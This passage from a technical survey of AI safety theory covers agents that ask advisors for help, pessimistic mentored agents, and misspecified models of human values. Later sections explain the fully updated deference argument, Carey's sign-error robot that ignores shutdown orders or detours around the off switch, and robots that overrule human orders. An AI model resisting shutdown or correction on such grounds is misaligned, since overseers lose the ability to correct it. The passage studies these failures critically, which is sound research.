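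The advisor need not be perfect. They choose better actions more often than worse ones, and a number $\beta(t)$ sets how strongly they favour the better ones. In every round, the agent works out what it expects to lose, over its whole future, by taking each action instead of the one that an agent with full knowledge would take. If some action has an expected loss below

$$\frac{1}{\beta(t)\,t^{1/3}},$$

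the agent acts alone. Otherwise it hands over.

In a summary under the post, a reader explains where the exponent comes from. If $t^{1/3}$ in the threshold is replaced with $t^{1/x}$, the agent still acts alone in most of about $t$ rounds, so its own mistakes add up to at most about $t^{1-1/x}/\beta$. It hands over in at most about $t^{2/x}$ rounds, because it learns something from each handover and has only a finite amount to learn. The advisor's imperfect choices lose about $1/\beta$ in each of those rounds, for a total of at most about $t^{2/x}/\beta$. The two losses grow at the same rate when $1 - 1/x = 2/x$, which gives $x = 3$. Both are then about $t^{2/3}/\beta$, and they vanish only if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$.

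Kosoy gives a toy case with three actions. Action 0 leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 and action 2 gives a reward of 1, and neither has any other effect. The agent knows the three effects but not which action has which, so it has six hypotheses. The advisor almost never takes the trap action, but takes action 2 only slightly more often than action 1, because one wasted round matters little over a long horizon. The advisor's average reward when acting alone would therefore be barely more than 0.5 per round.

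The agent hands over to the advisor for about $t^{2/3}$ rounds, observes which action the advisor takes most often, and takes that action from then on. It needs this many rounds because the advisor's preference can be weak. Under Kosoy's condition, the advisor has to favour action 2 by a factor somewhat larger than $1 + t^{-1/3}$, and detecting a preference of size $\delta$ takes about $1/\delta^2$ observations. For a horizon of a million rounds, the preference is at least about 1%, so the agent hands over for about 10,000 rounds. It then earns a full point in every round, almost twice as much as the advisor.

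In the comments, a reader objected that an advisor who errs at random will sometimes enter a trap, so an agent that relies on this advisor will also fall into one with some positive probability $p$. Over $t$ rounds, the agent's expected loss is then about $pt$ points, so its regret grows linearly in $t$ rather than sublinearly. Kosoy replied that this is true of a fixed policy judged over longer and longer periods. In her model, both the agent's and the advisor's policies depend on the horizon, and the probability of a trap shrinks as the horizon grows. If that probability is 1% for a million rounds and 0.1% for a billion, the expected loss rises from 10,000 points to a million, but falls from 1% of the total to 0.1%.

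Her reply answers the mathematical objection, but it assumes a very reliable advisor. In the toy case with a million rounds, her condition requires the advisor's chance of taking the trap action in any one round to be below roughly $e^{-10{,}000}$, and no person is that reliable. A chance of one in a million would be enough in the toy case, since 10,000 handovers would then have a 99% chance of avoiding the trap. But the advisor's error rate still has to fall as the horizon grows, and there is a limit to how careful a person can be.

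An agent that always saw some chance of an infinitely bad outcome would hand over control forever, but Kosoy's model has no infinite losses. Discounting makes the total value of the future finite, so a trap can cause only a finite loss, and the agent can accept a small enough risk of that. As the horizon grows, the agent hands over control in more rounds, but these make up a smaller share of the total.

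Her theorem also covers "corrupt" states, in which the advisor's choices stop being informative, perhaps because the agent has manipulated the advisor or somebody has sabotaged the channel between them. For these states, the theorem requires the advisor to avoid corruption as strongly as if the agent would act as badly as possible from then on. Kosoy considers this requirement much too strong in general, because by the time corruption occurs the agent may know enough to continue safely without the advisor.

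### Checking an action against every hypothesis

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, a later post, assumes much less about the advisor. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must have some positive chance of taking a nearly optimal action. But the post also assumes that the agent sees its rewards and that the environment has a finite number of states.

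Kosoy's 2019 paper turns this into an explicit algorithm. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of an interval, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities. This is posterior sampling. It plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis until the interval ends.
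2. Before each action, it goes through all the hypotheses it still holds. If the advisor would never take this action under one of them, the agent hands the round over.
3. It updates its beliefs on the new state and, after a handover, on the advisor's choice.
4. It drops every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

If the agent drops the hypothesis it was following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check, and hands over control if none does.

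The check works because the advisor never enters a trap, so any action the advisor might take is safe. In the example with actions a and b, suppose the agent draws the hypothesis that a is safe. Under the other hypothesis the advisor would never take a, so the agent hands over. The advisor takes a, which rules out the other hypothesis, and the agent needs no further help. Step 4 lets the agent take calculated risks, because otherwise an extremely unlikely hypothesis could force a handover in every round. This step also creates a small chance, at most about $\eta$ times the number of hypotheses, that the agent drops the true hypothesis.

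Leaving out constants, regret grows as $t^{3/4}$ and the number of handovers as $t^{1/4}$. Over a million rounds, this gives a regret of about 31,600 points and only about 32 handovers. The agent needs the advisor less often than in the first model because it sees its own rewards. It uses the advisor to learn which actions are safe, and can then find out by itself which safe action gives the highest reward.

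The constants are large, however. As a share of the total possible reward, the bound on regret is a fixed constant times

$$\left(\frac{N^6 \ln N\,(1/\epsilon + |A|)(\tau + 1)}{t}\right)^{1/4}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of hypotheses, $|A|$ is the number of actions, $\epsilon$ is the advisor's minimum chance of taking an optimal action, and $\tau$ is roughly how many points a recoverable mistake loses. With ten hypotheses, three actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\tau = 1$ and an assumed fixed constant of 1, the bound exceeds the total possible reward until the horizon reaches about 60 million rounds. It falls to 10% of that reward only at about 600 billion rounds. The theorem guarantees nothing better than this bound, though the algorithm may do far better in practice.

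*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* acknowledges that its assumptions are still unrealistic for human advisors. The theorem assumes an advisor who never enters a trap, and such an advisor can already avoid every catastrophe. The theorem is therefore of little use to anyone who wants an AI system to prevent catastrophes that people would not avoid themselves.

### Assuming the worst

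An agent can also avoid traps by being pessimistic. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the advisor's rationality in Kosoy's model.) The agent then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

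Suppose a familiar action is worth 0.5. An untried action is worth 0.9 in the first of two models, which has probability 0.97, and nothing in the second, which has probability 0.03. Its average value is about 0.87, so an ordinary Bayesian agent takes it. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.95$ also takes it, because the first model alone covers more than 95% of its belief. With $\beta = 0.98$, the agent must also consider the second model, where the untried action is worth nothing, so it stays with the familiar action.

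Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor who can choose an action on its behalf. In each round, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, and computes how much reward the mentor would get in that world. It calls the mentor if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. Suppose the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, as in the example, and the draws imply that the mentor would take the untried action and get 0.9. If the random amount is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent calls one time in five. It always calls if its best policy has a worst-case value of zero.

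Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the limit, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of a call tends to zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let $E$ be such an event, for example the deletion of the archive. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

$$\frac{1 - \beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true model and $c_E$ is a constant that depends on the event.

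The proof relies on a pessimistic twin of the true model. The twin makes the same predictions until $E$ happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Observations made before $E$ can't favour either model, so the twin's probability stays at $c_E$ times that of the true model. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent always takes the twin into account. Causing $E$ then looks worthless to the agent, so it does something else or calls the mentor. The designers don't need to describe $E$ or even to have thought of it.

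This protection requires extreme pessimism. If the true model starts with a probability of 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, the designers must set $1 - \beta$ to one ten-millionth to keep the risk at 1%. Cohen and Hutter point out that the designers could let the mentor act for a while first, which would usually raise the probability of the true model. The theorem also applies to beneficial events that have never happened, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave it to its mentor to bring about most events for the first time.

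The agent can still do better than the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½. The agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. It has good evidence about both actions, so it has no reason to keep choosing the worse one out of pessimism.

The agent's hypotheses must include both the true world and the mentor's policy. Cohen and Hutter allow infinitely many hypotheses, but the calculations are then intractable. Their theorems also give no rate, so they don't limit how many times the agent calls the mentor in its first million rounds.

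### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that uses no rewards. It tries to act as a human demonstrator would, in a world that never restarts. The paper compares the setting of earlier theory to a driver who gets a new car after every crash, and its own setting to a driver who has only one car.

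The agent keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator, each of which gives a probability to every action. It takes a model seriously if the model's probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that model and all more probable ones. It then takes each action $a$ with the lowest probability that any serious model $\pi$ gives it, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask:

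$$P(\text{ask}) = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi}\,\pi(a).$$

If one model gives "accept" a probability of 0.7 and "decline" 0.3, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4, the agent accepts with probability 0.6, declines with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.1. It always asks if one model gives "accept" a probability of 1 and the other gives "decline" a probability of 1, and it never asks if the models give the same probabilities, even if they put the demonstrator's choice at 0.5 each way. The agent therefore asks only when the models differ in ways that further answers could resolve.

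Cohen and colleagues tested the agent on an imaginary travel agency with three fussy clients. For each restaurant booking, the demonstrator makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She says "yes" to each with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. With four choices for each of three clients, there are $3^{12}$, or about 531,000, possible models. A client quits if the bookings no longer look like the demonstrator's. In 20 runs of 32,768 rounds each, the agent asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. A client requests a booking in three eighths of the rounds, so the agent asked for help with roughly 4% of the bookings.

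Cohen and colleagues first prove an upper bound on the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities over the agent's whole life, so the expected number of questions in $n$ rounds grows no faster than $n^{2/3}$, the same rate as in Kosoy's toy case. But the bound is extremely loose. If all the travel agency models start with equal probability, the bound is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, which would allow the agent to ask in every round for that many rounds. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible.

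Their main result is that if the demonstrator would be very unlikely to cause some event, the agent is also unlikely to cause it, as long as the true demonstrator remains among the models the agent takes seriously. The theorem holds however bad the event is, so it covers traps. The guarantee is strong for events that the demonstrator would never cause, but almost useless for events that are merely rare. With two actions, a prior probability of ½ for the true model, $\alpha = 0.1$ and only 100 rounds, the bound falls below 1 only if the demonstrator would cause the event with a probability below about $e^{-1{,}063}$.

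The designers must estimate the prior probability of the true demonstrator and set $\alpha$ well below it. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the agent more likely to keep the true demonstrator among the models it considers, but the agent also keeps more wrong models and so asks more questions.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, changed the agent's objective from maximising the sum of its payoffs to maximising their product. In each round the agent sees an input, such as a patient's scan, and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product is the chance of surviving all $T$ rounds. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in every round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

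Write $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ for the payoff of action $y_t$ on input $x_t$, and $\pi^m(x_t)$ for the mentor's action. Regret is the difference between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

This regret can never exceed 1, so a guarantee that it is sublinear would be useless. Plaut and colleagues instead want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question to tend to zero as $T$ grows. The agent never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe occurred but not how probable it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions.

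In their first theorem, Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case expected regret tends to 1 for any algorithm that asks a sublinear number of questions. This means that in some environment the mentor is perfectly safe, yet the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their proof divides the range of inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and knowing which one doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in any other section. The wrong action is slightly dangerous in the middle of a section and harmless at the edges.

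Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the wrong action causes a catastrophe with a probability of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections. It guesses in the other 9,000 and is wrong about half the time, which adds up to about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but together they reduce the agent's chance of survival to about $e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000}$, or 0.001%.

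If there were a million sections, each wrong action would be a hundred times less dangerous, and even an agent that always guessed would probably survive. Plaut and colleagues therefore let the number of sections grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of rounds.

By the accounting argument in the last section, an agent with sublinear regret and a fixed penalty per question must ask in a vanishing share of rounds. In the worst case considered here, an agent that asks this rarely is almost sure to cause a catastrophe. The theorem shows that no such agent is safe in every environment, but it does not rule out safety in some.

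### When the agent can safely ask less

Plaut and colleagues then add two conditions under which the agent can have both low regret and few questions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. They measure how hard a class is to learn in two standard ways. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner, even though some policy in the class is always right. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough for any sequence of inputs. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are random enough that an adversary cannot concentrate them on the hardest cases.

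The second condition, which they call local generalization, is that lessons transfer between similar inputs. If the agent copies what the mentor did on input $x'$ when it faces input $x$, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's own action by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

Without such a condition, a single departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal. The agent would then have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible even if the mentor's policy class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are somewhat random.

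The algorithm keeps a finite, weighted list of policies that approximates the class. In randomly chosen rounds, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen a different action. This is a version of Hedge, a standard learning algorithm. In the other rounds, the agent draws a policy according to the weights and looks up that policy's action. It then finds the most similar earlier input for which the mentor, when asked, chose that action. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action.

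Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the harm each one does. Suppose a single number describes each input and there are a million rounds. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the algorithm asks for help in 10% of rounds, chosen at random, and treats an input as familiar if it lies within 0.0001 of a suitable earlier one. It makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most about 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.01. Without the familiarity check, a single mistake could cause a catastrophe.

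When $n$ numbers describe each input, the extra risk shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help shrinks as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. Both tend to zero, but very slowly when $n$ is large. With ten numbers, the agent would ask in 72% of a million rounds, and it would need $10^{42}$ rounds to bring that share down to 10%.

### Earning reward as well as surviving

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes, in which each action affects which state comes next. The agent may enter states from which it cannot return, the number of states may be infinite, and nobody resets the agent. Regret is now the mentor's total reward minus the agent's. Both start in the same state but then follow their own paths,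 so if the agent enters a trap, all the reward the mentor goes on to collect counts towards the agent's regret.

The proof has three steps. The first takes any algorithm that learns from an answer in every round and turns it into one that asks in randomly chosen rounds and learns only from those. If the original makes at most $R(k)$ mistakes in $k$ rounds, the new one makes at most $\frac{T}{k}R(k)$ in $T$ rounds, asking $k$ questions on average. The second step adds the familiarity check, which turns an algorithm that makes few mistakes into one that avoids catastrophe.

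The third step shows that any algorithm with this guarantee also earns nearly as much as the mentor. The agent never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them and the guarantee holds for every payoff function that meets the transfer condition. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving to particular states. With those payoffs, the bound on catastrophe limits how far the agent strays from the states the mentor would have reached.

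Both regret and the number of questions grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. If each state is described by one number ($n = 1$) and there are a million rounds ($T = 10^6$), the agent asks about 31,600 questions and has a regret of about 31,600 points. The table compares the two algorithms when the aim is only to avoid catastrophe. The figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how fast the bounds change, not what a real agent would do.

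| Numbers that describe an input | Rounds with a question, 2024 algorithm | Extra risk, 2024 algorithm | Rounds with a question, 2025 algorithm | Extra risk, 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% | 53% | 53% |

Describing a scan or a conversation takes far more than ten numbers, unless somebody finds a compact description that still captures what matters for safety. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide. If the risk of cancer rises sharply at 3 mm, describing the spots by size alone violates the transfer condition, because two similar inputs need different treatment. The agent must be able to tell when a state is far from the ones it has asked about. This is hard, but easier than constructing a good description, which the agent doesn't have to do itself.

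### Assumptions, benchmarks and prices

| Result | Main assumptions | Benchmark | Questions or handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Truth among the hypotheses; advisor errs less as the horizon grows | Best policy | About $t^{2/3}$; a price can be added |
| *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* | Finite hypotheses and states; advisor never enters a trap | Best policy | About $t^{1/4}$; counted |
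| Cohen and Hutter | True world and mentor among the hypotheses | Mentor, from the agent's current position | Probability tends to zero, with no rate; counted |
| Cohen and colleagues | Demonstrator among the hypotheses; well-chosen $\alpha$ | Demonstrator's behaviour | At most about $n^{2/3}$; counted |
| Plaut and colleagues, survival only | Learnable mentor policy; transfer between similar inputs | Mentor's chance of survival | $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$; counted |
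| Plaut and colleagues, decision processes | The same | Mentor's total reward from the same start | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$; counted |

Traps make the choice of benchmark especially important. Cohen and Hutter's performance theorem compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current state. An agent that has already fallen into a trap passes this test easily, because the mentor could do no better from there, so protection against traps has to come from their theorem about unprecedented events. In both of Kosoy's models, the benchmark is the best policy, so the agent can do much better than a mediocre advisor. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. If the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, an agent with no regret may cause one too.

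Only Kosoy's first model explicitly allows for a penalty on each handover, which she says requires just a simple adjustment to the proof. At 0.05 points each, 10,000 handovers would subtract 500 points from a total of nearly a million. In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues keep the number of questions separate from regret because they see no clear way to weigh one against the other. For decision processes, a designer could still add a fixed penalty per question, and the total would remain sublinear. This doesn't work when the aim is only to survive, because the extra risk has to shrink to zero while the number of questions keeps growing. Any fixed penalty would soon outweigh the risk that the questions are meant to reduce.

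All six results require the agent's hypotheses to include the truth, or at least the mentor's true policy. When mistakes are recoverable, an agent that has left out the truth may still notice that its predictions are failing and ask the overseer, but when there are traps, it may fall into one first. Kosoy's algorithm, for example, approves an action if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take it. If these hypotheses are all wrong in the same way, the agent can take a fatal action without asking.

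## When the agent's model of human values is wrong

An agent can ask every question its calculations recommend, stop at the right moment by its own reckoning, and then do something the overseer doesn't want for the rest of its time. In the running example, the agent with 1,000 rounds ahead assumes that each answer is right with probability 0.8, and it starts acting alone once "yes" leads by seven. Suppose the overseer does not want the action but often says "yes" to get rid of the question, so that 60% of the answers are "yes". Each answer then moves the agent's log-odds towards "wanted" by an average of

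$$0.6 \ln 4 - 0.4 \ln 4 \approx 0.277.$$

The agent asks an average of about 32 questions and has about a 96% chance of settling on the unwanted action. When it does, it estimates its chance of being wrong at about 0.00003. It then loses 2 points in every round.

Asking more questions would make this worse. If the agent waited for a lead of 20 in either direction, it would choose wrongly with a probability of 99.97%. Suppose another agent got the same answers but knew that this overseer says "yes" 80% of the time when they want the action and 60% of the time when they don't. Its belief would drift toward the truth by about 0.105 per answer, and after a hundred answers it would usually be right. The first agent interprets the answers by the wrong rule, so each further answer tends to strengthen its mistake.

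A model is misspecified if its prior excludes the true reward function or, as here, if its rule for interpreting human behaviour as evidence is wrong. Bayes' rule does not detect either fault, because it only compares the candidates. The agent's two candidates predict "yes" rates of 80% and 20%. If the actual rate is 60%, neither fits, but the agent grows more and more confident in the first because 80% is closer. The overseer can still step in without being asked, but the agent may have a reason to prevent that.

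### The argument from fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains why an agent that is unsure of its values might still resist being shut down. The agent in its example gives a probability of 1/3 to each of three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$. No single outcome is nearly best for all three. The agent believes that the overseers act in ways that suit whichever one is right. It starts to pursue $U_1$, sees the overseers reach for the shutdown button, and concludes that $U_1$ is wrong. It then gives $U_2$ and $U_3$ a probability of 1/2 each.

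The agent could carry on with $U_1$, switch to $U_2$ or $U_3$, pursue the best compromise between those two, or shut down and leave the overseers to pursue their own values. Write $u$ for the outcome of the compromise, and $v_2$ and $v_3$ for what the overseers would bring about if $U_2$ or $U_3$ were right. The agent prefers shutdown to the compromise if

$$\tfrac12 U_2(u) + \tfrac12 U_3(u) < \tfrac12 U_2(v_2) + \tfrac12 U_3(v_3).$$

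Suppose the agent would score 1 on the candidate it pursues and 0 on the other. The compromise would score 0.55 on each, and the overseers would score 0.7 on the right one. The expected score is then 0.5 for a guess, 0.55 for the compromise and 0.7 for shutdown. The agent shuts down, even though it could do better than the overseers if it knew what they know.

But the agent has a sixth option. It can avoid the shutdown, find out which function is right, and then pursue that one. If resisting and learning together lose 0.1, this option is worth 0.9, so the agent resists. The argument has four premises:

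1. The agent defers only because the overseer knows something about its goal that it does not.
2. It can acquire this knowledge by watching or asking the overseer, without giving up control.
3. Once it has the knowledge, it can pursue the goal better than the overseer can.
4. It can foresee all this, so it compares shutdown with what it could achieve after learning, rather than with what it could achieve now.

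Under the fourth premise, the agent can resist before it has finished learning, because expecting to learn is enough to make it resist.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) retells the argument with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People tell the AI that it should let them switch it off, because they know the colour and it doesn't. The AI asks them which colour they like. Once it learns that the answer is red, it has no reason left to defer to them.

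If the agent had learned the right values, its resistance might do no harm. But suppose $T$ is the utility function it arrives at after seeing all the evidence it can reasonably get, with any remaining uncertainty averaged out. According to Arbital, $T$ will probably be far from what people value for every prior they know how to write down. The agent will still resist attempts to replace $T$, as an agent with a fixed goal would. It will also resist changes to its prior, since a new prior would lead to something other than $T$.

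### Why the obvious repairs conflict

Arbital shows that designers would undermine the agent's reason to defer if they tried to keep it deferring by making it believe that it cannot learn any more. Shutdown is attractive to the agent only if the overseers would act differently depending on whether $U_2$ or $U_3$ is right. But then the agent can learn which one is right by watching them.

Suppose the designers remove that clue, so that the overseers do the same thing in both cases. Then $v_2$ and $v_3$ are a single outcome $v$. The compromise $u$ is the outcome with the highest average score among all those the agent can bring about. If the agent can bring about anything that the overseers can, then

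$$\tfrac12 U_2(v) + \tfrac12 U_3(v) \le \tfrac12 U_2(u) + \tfrac12 U_3(u),$$

and the condition for preferring shutdown cannot hold. An agent whose uncertainty has nothing to do with human behaviour has no reason to defer in the first place.

The agent can fall between these extremes, because it may learn slowly or lose a lot by resisting. In the numerical example, it prefers shutdown if learning and resisting would lower its score by more than 0.3. It would also accept shutdown if it expected the overseers to repair and restart it, and thought the repaired version would score 0.95. However, an agent whose candidates all leave out what people value would expect the repaired version to pursue something worthless.

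Arbital suggests that the agent would need the stranger belief that its own conclusions will be wrong even after it accounts for the overseers' attempt to stop it. This is difficult because an agent normally updates on what it learns and then trusts the result. Arbital compares this to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told him that whichever he chooses will be fatal. Some nonstandard decision theories can represent such a situation, but nobody has shown that they produce an agent that shuts down when it should.

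### How much the argument proves

Ivan Vendrov thinks this is a weak argument against building agents that are unsure of their values. He considers only the case where the true values are among the agent's candidates. The agent then resists shutdown because it expects that staying on will better serve the overseer's own values. If it is right, the overseer loses by shutting it down. Otherwise its beliefs are wrong, and a programming error that corrupts an agent's beliefs could defeat almost any approach to alignment. Vendrov is not confident that the approach works, since developers may favour systems that act effectively over systems that reason accurately about what they don't know, but he thinks this problem has little to do with updated deference.

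Paul Christiano answered that uncertainty about values does not by itself make an agent corrigible once it has seen all the evidence. Designers therefore still need a learning procedure that would reach the right values with unlimited data. Many researchers think such a procedure is very hard to write, and they became interested in corrigibility because it seemed to avoid the problem. The argument matters to them because it shows that uncertainty does not avoid it. Vendrov and Christiano agree that the difficulty lies in the prior and in how the agent learns, and Christiano allows that uncertainty could still help if the agent would take a long time to learn everything.

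Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the same point in Astral Codex Ten. Russell's research centre at Berkeley developed the approach, and Yudkowsky's institute criticised it. Russell applied the reasoning of the off-switch game to the sixth option. Continuing to run and observe is itself an action, and the agent should let the human decide unless it is sure that the human would allow it. He added that the paperclip AI is certain of a terrible goal only because somebody gave it a prior that assigns zero probability to every other goal. A very small error in the prior might not matter, since an agent that secured 99.9% of the attainable value would probably do far better than people could on their own.

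Yudkowsky replied that the agent need not be certain before it stops investigating. It stops when the benefit of further information no longer outweighs the drawbacks of getting it, and then maximises the average of the remaining possibilities. He expects that average to be far from human values under any learning rule that anyone can now state. On this view, the drawbacks of asking add to the danger because they can lead the agent to stop asking while its model is still wrong. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether an agent can end up with a wrong model that nothing will correct.

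Russell's figure of 99.9% depends on the assumption that a small error in the agent's model causes a small loss. An example in Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows how a single wrong sign can cause a much larger loss.

### A sign error that defeats the off switch

A human knows the value of a parameter $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the robot does not. The robot can follow a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan worth $2 - 52\theta$. With probability 0.9, the robot has the correct formula. With probability 0.1, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, so the robot believes the risky plan is worth $2 + 52\theta$. The robot doesn't suspect its formula could be wrong.

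| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky plan, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky plan, value according to the faulty robot | 2 | 54 |
| Safe plan | 1 | 1 |
| Shutting down partway through the risky plan | 0 | 0 |

The human first recommends a plan. If the robot starts on the risky plan, the human can tell it to shut down before it does any harm. The robot assumes that the human recommends the best action at least 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random.

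Suppose $\theta$ is 1 and the robot has the faulty formula. The human recommends the safe plan. The robot calculates that the risky plan is worth 2 or 54, depending on $\theta$, which is better than the safe plan either way, so it starts on the risky plan. The human then tells it to shut down. The robot values shutting down at 0, so it carries on, and the human loses 50 points. The robot has a good prior over $\theta$, and it asked for and received correct advice. But in its model, no value of $\theta$ makes either the recommendation or the shutdown order sensible, so it has to treat both as random slips. Slips are equally likely for either value of $\theta$, so they don't change its beliefs, however often the human repeats the order.

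This case arises 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 points to the expected outcome. The other cases contribute at most 1.45 points, so the human does better not to use the robot. Carey points out that the earlier guarantees do not apply because they require the robot's posterior to be correct.

An error in the prior has the same effect. If the robot has the correct formula but a prior that rules out $\theta = 1$, it is certain that the risky plan is worth 2, and it again treats an order to stop as a mistake. Ruling out the truth is far more dangerous than giving it a very low probability, because no number of orders can raise a probability of zero. If the robot instead gave $\theta = 1$ a probability of one in a billion, and the human gave the wrong order only 0.5% of the time, each order to stop would multiply the odds of $\theta = 1$ by 199, and the robot would stop after four independent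 orders.

Carey then considers a robot hard-coded to shut down on command. The human can recommend the safe plan and order a shutdown if the robot ignores the recommendation. This strategy earns 1 point with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The protection disappears if the robot can reach the same goal by a route that avoids the shutdown button. The faulty robot takes that route because it believes the human might order a shutdown by mistake.

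Rewarding the robot for shutting down fails here much as it did for Soares and colleagues. A reward of 100 points makes even the working version shut down. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would have expected to earn by continuing from the button, it accepts shutdown when the detour loses it 0.01 points and avoids the button when the detour gains it 0.01. As Carey remarks, the robot might well gain a little by using the button's parts or computing power for something else.

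### When the model leaves out something that matters

A careful programmer might catch a sign error, but it is much harder to avoid leaving something out of a model of human values. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order in every round, without giving up any reward to get it, and decides whether to follow it. Each action has measurable features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The human knows the weights, and the robot infers them from the human's orders, which are usually good but sometimes mistaken.

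Milli and colleagues measured the robot's obedience, the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, the extra reward it earns compared with a robot that follows every order. If the robot's model is correct, the best policy earns at least as much reward as following every order, and following every order is optimal only if the human never errs. As the robot learns the weights, its obedience falls until it follows only the optimal orders. If 70% of the human's orders are optimal, for instance, the robot eventually obeys about 70% of the time. A human who makes more mistakes has more to gain from such a robot in the long run, but the robot learns more slowly from that human's orders.

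The same decline in obedience does harm if the robot's model is wrong. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues removed some features from the model or added irrelevant ones. With features missing, the robot obeyed less than it should have and sometimes earned less than it would have by following every order. With extra features, it obeyed more than it would have with the correct model but still eventually gained the full advantage over following every order. They concluded that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

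A smaller case shows where the loss comes from. Suppose that in each round the robot chooses between two options that differ in two features, and that the differences are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The human cares twice as much about the second feature as about the first and never gives a wrong order, but the robot can measure only the first. It correctly learns that the human likes that feature, and then always picks the option that has more of it. It overrules the human in about 35% of the rounds, and each time it does, it picks the worse option. On average, the robot's choice beats the alternative by 0.80 points, while the option the human orders beats it by 1.78. The robot keeps receiving orders, but it attributes the ones it can't explain to human error, so it comes to believe that the human is wrong more than a third of the time.

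How the robot estimates the weights also matters. A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate picks the weights that make the orders most probable and ignores its prior. If it misjudges how error-prone the human is, all its weights change by the same factor, which leaves its choices unchanged. The robot with the optimal Bayesian policy lacks this protection because it balances the orders against its prior according to how reliable it thinks the human is. The maximum likelihood robot is also at least as likely as any other in the study to follow the first order it receives, because it obeys whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice.

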